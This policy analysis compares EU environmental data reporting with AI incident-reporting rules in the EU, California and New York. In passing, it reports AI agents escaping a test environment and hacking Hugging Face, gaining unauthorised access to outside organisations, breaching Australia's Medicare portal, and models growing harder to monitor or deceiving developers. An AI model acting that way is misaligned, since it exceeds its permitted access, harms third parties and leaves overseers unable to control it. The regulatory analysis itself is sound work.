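These changes mostly removed duplicates or descriptions of procedure. The Commission has since proposed closing an entire database, SCIP, which the European Chemicals Agency runs and which holds information on hazardous substances in products. Since January 2021, companies that make, assemble, import or distribute an article containing more than 0.1% by weight of a substance of very high concern have had to notify the agency. They report roughly how much of the substance is present, where it is in the product and how to use the product safely. The database was meant to help waste operators and recyclers handle discarded products.

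In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* set out the case for repealing the SCIP database. Companies and others consulted by the Commission said that few people looked at the database and that the data were too complex for most of those who did. Critics also said that SCIP duplicated a duty under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, to pass on information about the same substances. The Commission expects digital product passports and better labels to make the database even less useful. The Parliament and the Council must both agree to the repeal.

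Low website traffic is poor evidence that the database is useless if a few recyclers download the data and use them every day. Companies that pay to fill in the database also have an interest in calling it useless. But if recyclers do ignore it, the complaint about complexity is serious, because the law was meant to serve them.

SCIP is closer to AI incident reporting than most of the EEA's data flows are, because companies report on their own products. Its designers defined all five elements of the duty and companies sent in the data, but few of the intended readers seem to have used it. An AI incident database could fail in the same way if it collects every field a regulator might want but gives a hospital or a small software firm nothing it can act on.

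The same proposal would set one EU-wide reporting frequency for the fees producers pay for managing their products' waste. Each country now chooses its own, so a company that sells in several countries reports the same kind of sales figures on different schedules.

### The AI duties

Four sets of rules show how legislators have written the duty to report AI incidents. Two are American laws, from California and New York.

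| Rules | Who reports | What | When | To whom | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Within 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 in the gravest cases | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Draft template |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates | AI Office | Commission template |
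| California | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable public authority | Set by the Office |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | Within 72 hours | The state | Set by the state |

#### High-risk systems

The text of the first duty appears in *Article 73*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. A provider must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law or a serious and irreversible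 disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

The reporting period can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital tells the software company about a failure ten days after noticing it, the company might have only five days left to report. To allow for this, the article lets companies send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

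After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities. The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. Only the notification to the Commission resembles an Eionet data flow, because it goes from a national body to a central one.

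The form is the least settled part. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a template for consultation on 26 September, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The Commission had not issued the final guidance when the forum updated its timeline in 2026.

#### General-purpose models

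Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if the training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must track serious incidents and report the relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures, "without undue delay".

The article gives no number of days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, as the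 Future of Privacy Forum notes.

The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can argue about what "undue" means.

The Code also covers evaluation results. Before releasing a model, a company must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks, including the tests it has run and the safeguards it has chosen. This duty is closer to a regular environmental data flow than incident reporting is, because the company must report even if nothing has gone wrong.

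#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

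California defines these incidents much more narrowly than the EU does. Its definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The public can also report incidents. The office keeps individual reports confidential, but from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. Like the Community reports under the 1991 directive, these summaries have a fixed publication date.

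New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred.

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer determines that an event meets the legal definition, while California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. A developer can discover that something odd has happened long before it makes that determination, so a company that investigates slowly could report later in New York than in California. Anyone comparing reporting delays across these laws will need to know when each incident took place and when the company learned of it.

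### What the 2026 regulation postponed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which delayed the high-risk rules, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that the Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to the preamble in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

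It is unclear whether the regulation postponed incident reporting. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a different chapter, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026.

However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Section 1, which defines those systems, is among the postponed parts. Until Section 1 starts to apply, in December 2027 or August 2028, Article 73 legally has nothing to apply to. A lawyer could argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses is clear enough to apply now, but an authority would take a considerable risk by fining a company on that basis. In practice, the duty will almost certainly start with the high-risk rules.

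Even then, it will miss many systems. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring program first sold in 2026 and never redesigned can stay in use for years without any duty to report its failures. According to the law's preamble, the exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. Early incident counts will therefore mostly cover newer systems, and a rising total may only mean that companies have replaced their old software.

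The regulation moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The rule that sends some reports to the AI Office also has a gap. If one company makes both the model and the high-risk system, the Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, but the regulation's text does not require it to tell the authority where the harm occurred. If the Dutch firm in the earlier example had built its own model, the Dutch authority would hear about the incident in Spain, but the Spanish authority might not. Many American companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority could receive a large share of these reports.

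### Overlap with other notices

One incident can trigger several reports under different laws. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a French hospital's network and copies patient records. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, the hospital must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Under data protection law, it has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. If the company that built the agent's model follows the Code of Practice, it has five days to report the incident to the AI Office. A bank in the hospital's position would also report to its financial supervisor.

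These reports overlap less than they seem to. The hospital knows what the intruder took and when, while the AI company knows what the agent was supposed to be doing. The hospital's report could also show that the AI company reported late, incompletely or not at all. But the two sets of reports go to different authorities, and a cybersecurity agency may not recognise from an ordinary break-in notice that an AI agent was responsible.

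The AI Act tries to limit duplicate reporting. If another EU law already requires equivalent reports, providers of certain high-risk systems have to use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. The same applies to makers of medical devices. A death caused by AI in a medical device would therefore be reported through the medical device system, and a count of AI incidents based only on Article 73 reports would miss it.

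In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident notices, run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would submit a notice once, and the portal would send it to each authority entitled to receive it. The proposal covers notices under the laws on cybersecurity, data protection, financial services, digital identity and critical services. It would also require organisations to report a personal data breach only if it is likely to put people at high risk, and would give them 96 hours instead of 72 to do so.

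The proposal does not connect the AI Act to the portal. Adding it would make sense, because an AI incident that involves hacking will often lead to notices under the other laws too. But a portal alone would not make the reports comparable, since each law would still require different information. It would help more if all notices about an incident carried the same case number, so that officials could match the hospital's report with the AI company's.

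### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

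The delay was at least two months, far longer than any deadline in the four sets of rules above. But none of them would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia:

- Article 73 sends reports to authorities in EU countries, and its high-risk rules had not started.
- Article 55 could have required a report to the AI Office, if the breach counted as a serious incident. Nothing in the article requires the Office to pass it on to a government outside the EU.
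- California's law probably did not apply, because nobody died or suffered an injury and the breach was not a catastrophe.
- New York's law was not yet in force.

Australia had no comparable AI law. Its data breach rules require the organisation that holds the records to report a break-in, but an organisation cannot report one it has not noticed. The government therefore depended on OpenAI to come forward.

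The date OpenAI found out also matters, because all four sets of deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident or confirms it. A developer may discover damage done by its agent only weeks later. If OpenAI found the breach in September, even a strict law would not have produced a report before then. Only a duty to monitor agents closely would have led to an earlier report.

In Australia's case, the reports lacked a recipient. Environmental reporting rarely has this problem because each country mainly reports on its own territory. An AI company can cause harm in a country where it has no office and no regulator, so a duty to report at home does little to help that country unless the home regulator must pass the report on.

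### The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's rules had their first real test after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The Commission seems to have received at least one report, as OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv headline. In August the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time to demand information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Virkkunen did not name the companies.

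The Commission took a harder tone in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that had to answer the EU AI Office's questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

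By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If a company can no longer follow what its agents are doing, it may fail to notice the incidents it has to report.

The repeated requests suggest that even a prompt notice does not give a regulator enough information. This may be partly because Article 55 requires only "relevant information" and leaves the company to judge what is relevant. Environmental laws had the same weakness when they had countries report in free text. The Commission's template should reduce the problem, but the follow-up questions about how companies have changed their practices would be hard to fit into any form.

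It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that some lawyers doubt it, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents involved models under test. If the lawyers are right, a company could have to report a failure in a customer's office but not an agent that escapes from the laboratory.

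The opposing argument is that the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models apply throughout a model's lifecycle. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, that lifecycle begins with the main training run, well before release. No court has yet decided between the two readings.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It could open formal investigations that month, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. If it does, the companies will have good reason to challenge the Act's reach in court, and the outcome would settle whether incidents during testing belong in the EU's incident data.

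## Common definitions and data formats

If the courts decide that failures during testing fall outside the AI Act, the EU's count of AI incidents will drop, although the models will behave as they did before. Differences between national definitions also distort comparisons. If Spain recorded 40 AI incidents in a year and Poland recorded 12, nobody could tell from the totals whether Spain had worse systems or its officials logged every complaint while Poland's logged only injuries.

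To be comparable, reports need a shared definition of the thing reported, a shared set of categories for sorting it (often called a taxonomy), and a data model, which is the list of fields, units and codes that every file must follow. Environmental reporting has had problems with too little agreement on these points and, at least once, with too much.

### Beaches, seas and rivers

In its 2017 fitness check, the European Commission reported that data on air quality, greenhouse gases and bathing water had become much easier to compare. In all three areas, the rules set explicit criteria for monitoring. For bathing water, EU law names two kinds of bacteria that laboratories must count and sets limits for each quality rating, so a beach rated "excellent" in Greece has met the same limits as one rated "excellent" in Denmark.

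The evidence for this is fairly weak. The Commission took the finding from a 2013 paper of its own and gave no figures for the improvement. The rules in these areas were also older than many others, and the Commission lists a law's maturity as a separate reason why reports improve.

The evidence from marine policy is stronger. The EU's marine directive requires countries to bring their waters to "good environmental status", but let each country decide what that meant and how to monitor it. The definitions differed so much that the Commission could not compare the countries. One government could, for instance, call a sea healthy once fish stocks stopped falling, and another only once they had recovered. The Commission had issued common criteria in 2010, but they left countries a lot of discretion, and it later reviewed them to make the results more comparable.

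Governments often argue, with some reason, that they should assess such things country by country or case by case. The Baltic is much less salty than the Mediterranean and has different fish, so a single threshold could be wrong for both. But this flexibility can make it harder to judge whether a law is working. Older EU laws set numerical limits on what a wastewater plant or a large power station could emit. In 1996 the EU took another approach for a wide range of industries and required permits based on the "best available techniques", which each country worked out case by case. The Commission then found it hard to tell whether the law was meeting its objectives.

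EU countries must report the measures they take to clean up their waters, such as upgrading a sewage plant. In the first round of reporting, in 2010, some countries listed 10 to 20 measures and others listed hundreds or thousands. The counts were a poor guide to effort, because one country might report a national programme as a single measure while another might list every local project.

For the next round, the EU drew up a list of 25 "key types of measures", each grouping measures that tackle the same pressure or serve the same purpose. Countries could keep their own measures and sort them under these shared headings, so the national programme and the hundred local projects were reported under the same heading. The Commission used the types successfully in its next review of the water law, and the EU later used them for the marine directive too.

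The headings do not show how much a country has done, since a government that upgraded one plant would report the same type as one that upgraded 500. A list of categories also cannot make up for missing measurements. Under the habitats directive, countries report a significant share of their assessments as "unknown", often because they do not monitor the species or habitat well enough. Reporting "unknown" is still better than guessing, because a guess would look just like a real result in the database.

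### INSPIRE and the cost of too much detail

INSPIRE, the 2007 directive on spatial data, required countries to identify which of their existing map data mattered for environmental policy, describe them, put them online and gradually publish them in common data models. It did not require countries to measure anything new. They had until the end of 2021 to finish.

The common data models were the hard part of INSPIRE. For example, one country might store a name, a boundary and a year for each nature reserve, in columns that its officials chose decades ago, while another might divide each reserve into zones and keep a record for each zone. INSPIRE requires both to convert their data to the same structure, with the same field names and codes. If they also keep their old systems, they have to repeat the conversion whenever the data change.

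The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Directive 2007/2/EC* (2022) reports that making data and services work together was the largest cost of the directive, known as INSPIRE. The evaluation drew on a consultancy's study, which included consultations in seven countries and a 12-week public consultation. The evaluators thought the directive's technical rules were too detailed, which made them hard to adapt to newer technology and kept countries from using off-the-shelf software. INSPIRE was still not enough by itself to make data usable across borders. For marine data, a separate network called EMODnet had to turn the data into something people could use.

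In December 2025 the Commission proposed to give up its powers under the directive to set rules on interoperability (making one country's data work with another's), online services, data sharing and reporting. It would repeal the existing rules in a separate procedure. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Commission expects countries to save 24% to 64% of their current costs, or EUR 6.36 million to EUR 16.96 million a year.

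Both ends of that range imply a current cost of about EUR 26.5 million a year for updating and maintaining the data and services. That is more than the EUR 22 million the Commission estimated for all environmental reporting in 2017, although the two figures cover different kinds of work. The top of the range is more than two and a half times the bottom, probably because nobody knows how much of the work countries would stop doing.

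The Commission's own evaluation provides the best defence of INSPIRE. The evaluators found that public administrations hardly shared any spatial data electronically in 2007 but had made considerable progress by 2022. Countries that had studied the costs and benefits in detail were getting roughly the results they had expected. The evaluators called the directive "still very relevant" and recommended simpler rules with some national discretion, which is a smaller step than removing the power to set common rules.

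The Commission argues that newer laws on open data already cover much of the same ground. A defender of INSPIRE could reply that publishing a file does not make one country's columns match another's. Countries that have finished converting their data have already paid for the most difficult part, so the proposal would save them only maintenance costs.

The Commission seems right that the rules were too detailed, but countries need some common fields for their data to be used together. This suggests that AI regulators should fix the meaning of the few fields they intend to compare and keep the technical format out of the law, so that officials can change it as software improves.

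### The OECD's definition of an AI incident

The closest thing to a common definition for AI comes from the OECD. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. It lists four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
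- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not done so. Its definition of a serious AI incident covers the same kinds of harm as an ordinary incident in a graver form, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions, which differ in what they count as an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and "near harm" events. AIAAIC, another public collection, also includes events that could cause harm, but only if they have become public. So if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse catches the mistake, the case is an incident for the AI Incident Database, a hazard for the OECD and not reportable under the AI Act.

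Some entries in the public databases do not fit the OECD's definition. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives the example of an AIAAIC entry about the ethics of some authors and the screening process at scientific journals.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that California's definition of a critical safety incident can cover an event before anyone is hurt. New York's final law adopts the same definition, though an earlier version would have set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The shared definition makes it possible to combine the two states' figures, even though their deadlines differ.

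The OECD's definition has already proved useful for comparing laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) used it to search for rules on reporting serious incidents. Of 105 records, 27 contained some duty or recommendation to report, and 78 confirmed that there was none. Without a common definition, the search would have had to rely on each government's own definition of an incident.

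### The AI Act's definition of a serious incident

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, but not identical. It covers:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's definition omits harm to communities, which the OECD includes. It also doesn't require breaches of fundamental rights to be "serious", so a single unfair rejection could in theory count. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, companies would report only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". The Commission wanted to avoid large numbers of reports that need no action.

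The draft is narrower than the OECD's definition in other ways too. It excludes harm that results from unexpected uses or unexpected mistakes by the system's operators, whereas the OECD has codes for misuse and human error. Its test for serious harm to property also seems designed for damaged objects. The damage must stop the owner from using the property as intended, and should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This works well for a crushed car, but it is much less clear how it would apply to a company that loses millions in an AI-assisted scam.

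The Act does not define "incident" by itself, and other EU laws use the term differently. For medical devices, it includes user errors caused by awkward design. Under the cybersecurity directive NIS2, it means an event that compromises data or the services that depend on them. Two officials in the same ministry could therefore agree that a hospital had an incident while referring to different events.

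Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the AI Act's definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The definition seems both narrow overall and unclear about borderline cases.

The definition also matters for AI agents that escape from testing. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face hack, but that future incidents like it may not be reportable. If an agent escapes but is caught before it does any damage, the incident would probably not meet any of the four conditions, although a regulator would want to know about it.

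The draft guidance was unfinished. Several lists of examples end in a placeholder, and the Commission promised to explain later how the duty fits with other reporting laws.

### The OECD's reporting framework and the EU's template

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turns the OECD's definition into a form. The OECD started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: its system for classifying AI, its news-based AI Incidents Monitor, its portal for product recalls and the AI Incident Database. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that supplied important details, for a total of 29.

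Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role in the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The other 22 are optional, including the date, the country, and the names of the system and the company behind it. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a member of the public may not know which company built the system. But a report with only the mandatory fields filled in cannot be tabulated by country or year. The OECD allows other users of the framework to make more fields mandatory, and a national regulator should do so.

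The EU's form for high-risk systems is the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has sections for administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's analysis and general comments. When it consulted on the draft, the Commission said it wanted to standardise the reporting process and harmonise what companies send to the authorities (*Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*).

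| Information | OECD framework | EU draft template |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Start and end, detection, and date the company knew it had to report |
| Place | Country or countries (optional) | Country of the authority responsible |
| AI system | Name and version (optional) | EU database number, name, model, serial and batch numbers, software and firmware versions |
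| Type of harm | Seven types, plus "other" (mandatory) | Seven types, plus "all other reportable incidents" |
| Severity | Five levels, from hazard to disaster, plus "other" (mandatory) | No field |
| Scale | Deaths, injuries, people affected, losses (optional) | Estimated number of users affected |
| Role of the AI system | Codes such as "direct cause" and "human error" (mandatory) | Free text |
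| Industry, task and autonomy | Codes (optional) | No separate fields |
| Action taken | Codes with a short explanation (optional) | Free text |

The EU template is better for following a case over time. A company can mark its report as initial, follow-up or final, and can state which other authorities it has told and under which law. The OECD framework is better for statistics, because it has more codes and less free text.

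Much of the EU template seems to come from forms for medical devices. It has fields for a serial number, a batch number and firmware, which suit a heart monitor but not a program that runs on a company's servers. One field refers to the company as the "manufacturer", a term generally not used in the AI Act for providers of AI systems. Medical device forms are an odd starting point, since most incidents with AI in medical devices will be reported through the medical device system instead.

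The field marked "Model", next to the catalogue number, is probably for the product's model number. A software company could easily enter the name of the AI model it uses instead, and the column would then hold two kinds of answer. Neither form has a proper field for the underlying general-purpose model. If 20 hiring programs used the same faulty model, the authorities would have to find the connection by reading the free text.

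The template also has no box for a widespread infringement, even though that classification shortens the reporting deadline to two days. The Commission has a different template for general-purpose models, with fields that follow the Code of Practice, according to Digital Policy Alert. Staff who want to match a report about a hiring program with one about the model it uses will have to compare two different forms.

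### One incident, coded twice

Suppose that in 2028 the Dutch firm from the earlier example sells its hiring program to a chain of care homes in Spain. The program runs on another company's model. Between 3 March and 28 April it rejects 640 people, most of them with Moroccan surnames. A manager had switched off the staff review of rejections. A recruiter notices the pattern on 2 May. Many of those rejected lose weeks of wages, and one is treated for depression.

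On the OECD form, the Dutch firm would probably code the program as a direct cause and add "human error" for the manager. It would tick rights, economic and psychological harm, and rate the severity as "serious incident". If it filled in the optional fields, it would also record Spain, the starting date, human resources as the business function, and 640 people affected. The autonomy level would be high, because nobody was checking the decisions.

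On the EU form, the firm would tick the box for fundamental rights. It might also tick the box for harm to health if the depression was serious enough, but the form has no box for lost wages. The firm would enter 3 March to 28 April as the incident dates and 2 May as the detection date, and leave the serial number, batch number and firmware fields empty. It would describe the manager's decision in the free text, where a statistician would not find it without reading the report.

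The field for the number of users affected is the most confusing. The firm's user is the care home chain, and the applicants never used the program. For the same event, one company could truthfully enter 1, counting the chain, and another could enter 640, counting the applicants. If a database adds up such answers, the total means very little.

Whether there is a report could even depend on the switched-off check. The firm might argue that the manager used the program in an unexpected way, which the draft guidance would exclude. The authority might answer that managers routinely skip manual checks and the firm should have foreseen it. The OECD's form would record the incident either way.

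If the Spanish authority wanted to convert the EU report to the OECD format, only two of the seven mandatory OECD fields would carry over directly, the description and the submitter's details. The type of harm would carry over in part. The authority could assume that the severity is "serious incident", since companies don't use the form for anything less serious, but it would have to write a title, read the text to classify the program's role and find supporting material elsewhere.

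Converting from the OECD format to the EU's is no easier. The OECD form groups death and injury under "physical" harm and separates them only in an optional field, whereas the EU form has a box for each. If the reporter skipped the optional field, someone would have to read the description to count deaths for the EU. The OECD form also has no field for when the company learned of the incident, so nobody could check whether the company reported it on time.

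If the recruiter had found the fault during a trial, before the program rejected anyone, the firm could have reported it to the OECD as a hazard. The AI Act would not have required a report, because nobody had been harmed. A Spanish authority that wanted to learn from such cases would have to ask firms to report them voluntarily.

### Categories and counting

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies rather than imposing one, on the view that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One, developed at CSET, sorts incidents by harm and separates harms that have happened from those that may yet happen. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), records what the system was for, which technology it used and why it failed. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

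The size of the forms may be one reason. According to Perset and colleagues, the CSET taxonomy has 70 criteria and GMF has 18. If volunteers need an hour to code one incident, coding thousands would take years. A national authority with two or three people working on AI would have the same difficulty, which is an argument for a short list of required codes.

GMF also lets coders mark a cause as "known" or "potential". AI regulators should copy this, because a company may only be guessing at the cause when it sends its first report. Analysts could then leave the guesses out of a table of causes.

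Categories can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the AI methods common before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Adding new categories fixes this but makes years harder to compare. Categories of harm are likely to last longer than categories of technology, since a death or a lost job will mean the same thing when the models have changed.

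Sidhu and colleagues think that several taxonomies are much less of a problem than several definitions. A database can use one taxonomy to classify incidents by cause and another to classify them by who was hurt. But a definition determines whether an incident is reported at all. If Poland never collected near misses, recoding its reports cannot add them to its figures.

A shared definition still does not settle what to count as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, among users in the United States. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When they estimated the number of harmful conversations behind those entries, the total went from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

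Nearly all of that increase must come from three entries that combined many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Six other entries described individual people, and three described safety tests. The problem grew sixfold by one measure and at least 5,000-fold by the other. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became, because many more people may have been using them and journalists may have been paying more attention.

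Mengesha and colleagues therefore propose that analysts write out the question before counting anything. Each question would follow a fixed pattern, asking how many harmful events occurred in a given period among specified people or systems with a specified exposure. For the hiring example, the question could be how many applicants screened by AI in Spain in 2028 were rejected because of their ethnicity. Neither form would provide enough information to answer it. The firm could report 640 rejections without saying whether it had screened 700 people or 50,000.

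### Standards under way

Standards bodies are also working on AI incident reporting, including ETSI, which writes European standards for telecommunications and digital technology, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that some of the relevant standards are still in development.

A technical standard would be a sensible place for field names, codes and file formats, because a standards body can revise it without a new law. ETSI also publishes its standards for free, while ISO usually sells them, which could matter to a volunteer database or a small authority. But standards can be late, which is partly why the EU delayed its high-risk AI rules. If an incident format arrived after the first reports, authorities would have the same problems water officials had in 2010.

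Meanwhile, researchers have proposed several formats. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal, 2025) suggests a common structure with new fields for severity, causes and harms. Sidhu and colleagues also offer a reporting template. Each new format may improve on the last, but it will not make reports comparable unless authorities agree to use it.

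The OECD argues that countries should align their forms now, because doing it later would be costly and inefficient. Experience with the water reports only partly supports this. Officials wrote their list of 25 types of measures after seeing the first round of reports, and the list worked. They could hardly have written such a good list in advance, but they could not properly compare the measures in the first round.

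AI authorities could do some of both. Before the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the Commission could add fields for the underlying model, the number of people harmed and the number exposed, and replace "users affected" with something clearer. After a year of reports, the AI Board's sub-group of market surveillance authorities could turn companies' most common free-text answers into codes. The template already has a version number, so the group could publish a table matching old codes to new ones.

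## How a report travels from a national authority to a shared database

A common form helps only if the completed copies reach someone who can compare them. In Eionet, for example, countries send each air quality reading twice. They send it first within hours, before anyone has properly checked it, and again after the end of the year, after national experts have checked it.

More than 4,000 stations measure air pollution across Europe, according to the EEA's *Air quality reports*. All 27 EU countries send in their results, as do the EEA's other members and most of its cooperating countries.

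### One reading from Porto

Suppose a station beside a busy road in Porto records 210 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre of air between 8 and 9 a.m. on 14 January 2025. The EU's hourly limit is 200, and a station may exceed it for up to 18 hours a year.

Portugal sends the reading to the EEA straight away. The EEA shows such readings on a map and uses them for its air quality index, labelling them as unverified. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12 December 2011* (2011) requires countries to state how far they have checked each value and allows them to replace it later. It requires the data within "a reasonable timeframe" after the public gets them, but in practice countries send them hourly. In a notice on the EEA's air quality portal, Houssiau (2024) gave countries until the end of June that year, or September at the latest, to send the hourly data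 by sFTP, a standard method of transferring files securely.

Meanwhile, national experts look for faults such as a power cut or an instrument that has drifted out of calibration. Suppose they find that the Porto instrument was reading too high and correct the 210 to 195. Portugal has until 30 September 2026, nine months after the year ends, to deliver the checked readings for all of 2025, so the corrected value for 14 January can arrive 20 months after the measurement.

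The correction could decide whether the station complied with the law, for example if the unverified data showed 19 hours above the limit and the corrected data showed only the 18 that the law allows. A Porto resident with asthma needs the reading that morning, even if it is slightly wrong, but a court would need the corrected one.

Analysts also use the early data. *Status report of air quality in Europe for year 2025* (Targa, Colina and colleagues, 2026) was published in April 2026, five months before the verified data were due. Its preliminary results showed that 5% of monitoring stations had exceeded the EU standards for PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) and 16% had exceeded those for ozone. The EEA offers the verified and unverified data as separate downloads, which makes it harder to mix them by accident.

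### From the national file to the EEA

Under the 2011 decision, each country names the only people who may deliver its data. In the file-based version of Reportnet, these reporters first convert the data to XML, a text format that uses labels to show what each value means. They then create an "envelope" in an online store called the Central Data Repository, upload the files and release the envelope to the public.

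Software checks that the files are consistent and that the measurements meet the EU's quality requirements. It also calculates the yearly averages and the number of hours above the limit. If each country calculated these figures itself, differences in how they handled missing hours could be mistaken for differences in air quality. The Commission acknowledges receipt. A country that later wants to correct its data must describe what has changed and why, and the new version becomes official once the Commission acknowledges it.

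Air quality data are still moving to Reportnet 3.0. The EEA's *On the e-Reporting of air quality data* (2025) gives 2027 as the deadline, and in July 2026 the agency published a guide for future deliveries through the new system. The checked data for 2025 were due in September 2026, so they probably went through the old system.

Eionet's *Reportnet 3.0 Reporter HowTo* (2024) describes reporting for data flows that already use the new system. The country's lead reporter logs in and can add colleagues, with permission either to read or to edit the data. Reporters type the data into a web form, import them from a file or send them directly from the country's own computer system. They can run the checks as often as they like and see a list of the errors.

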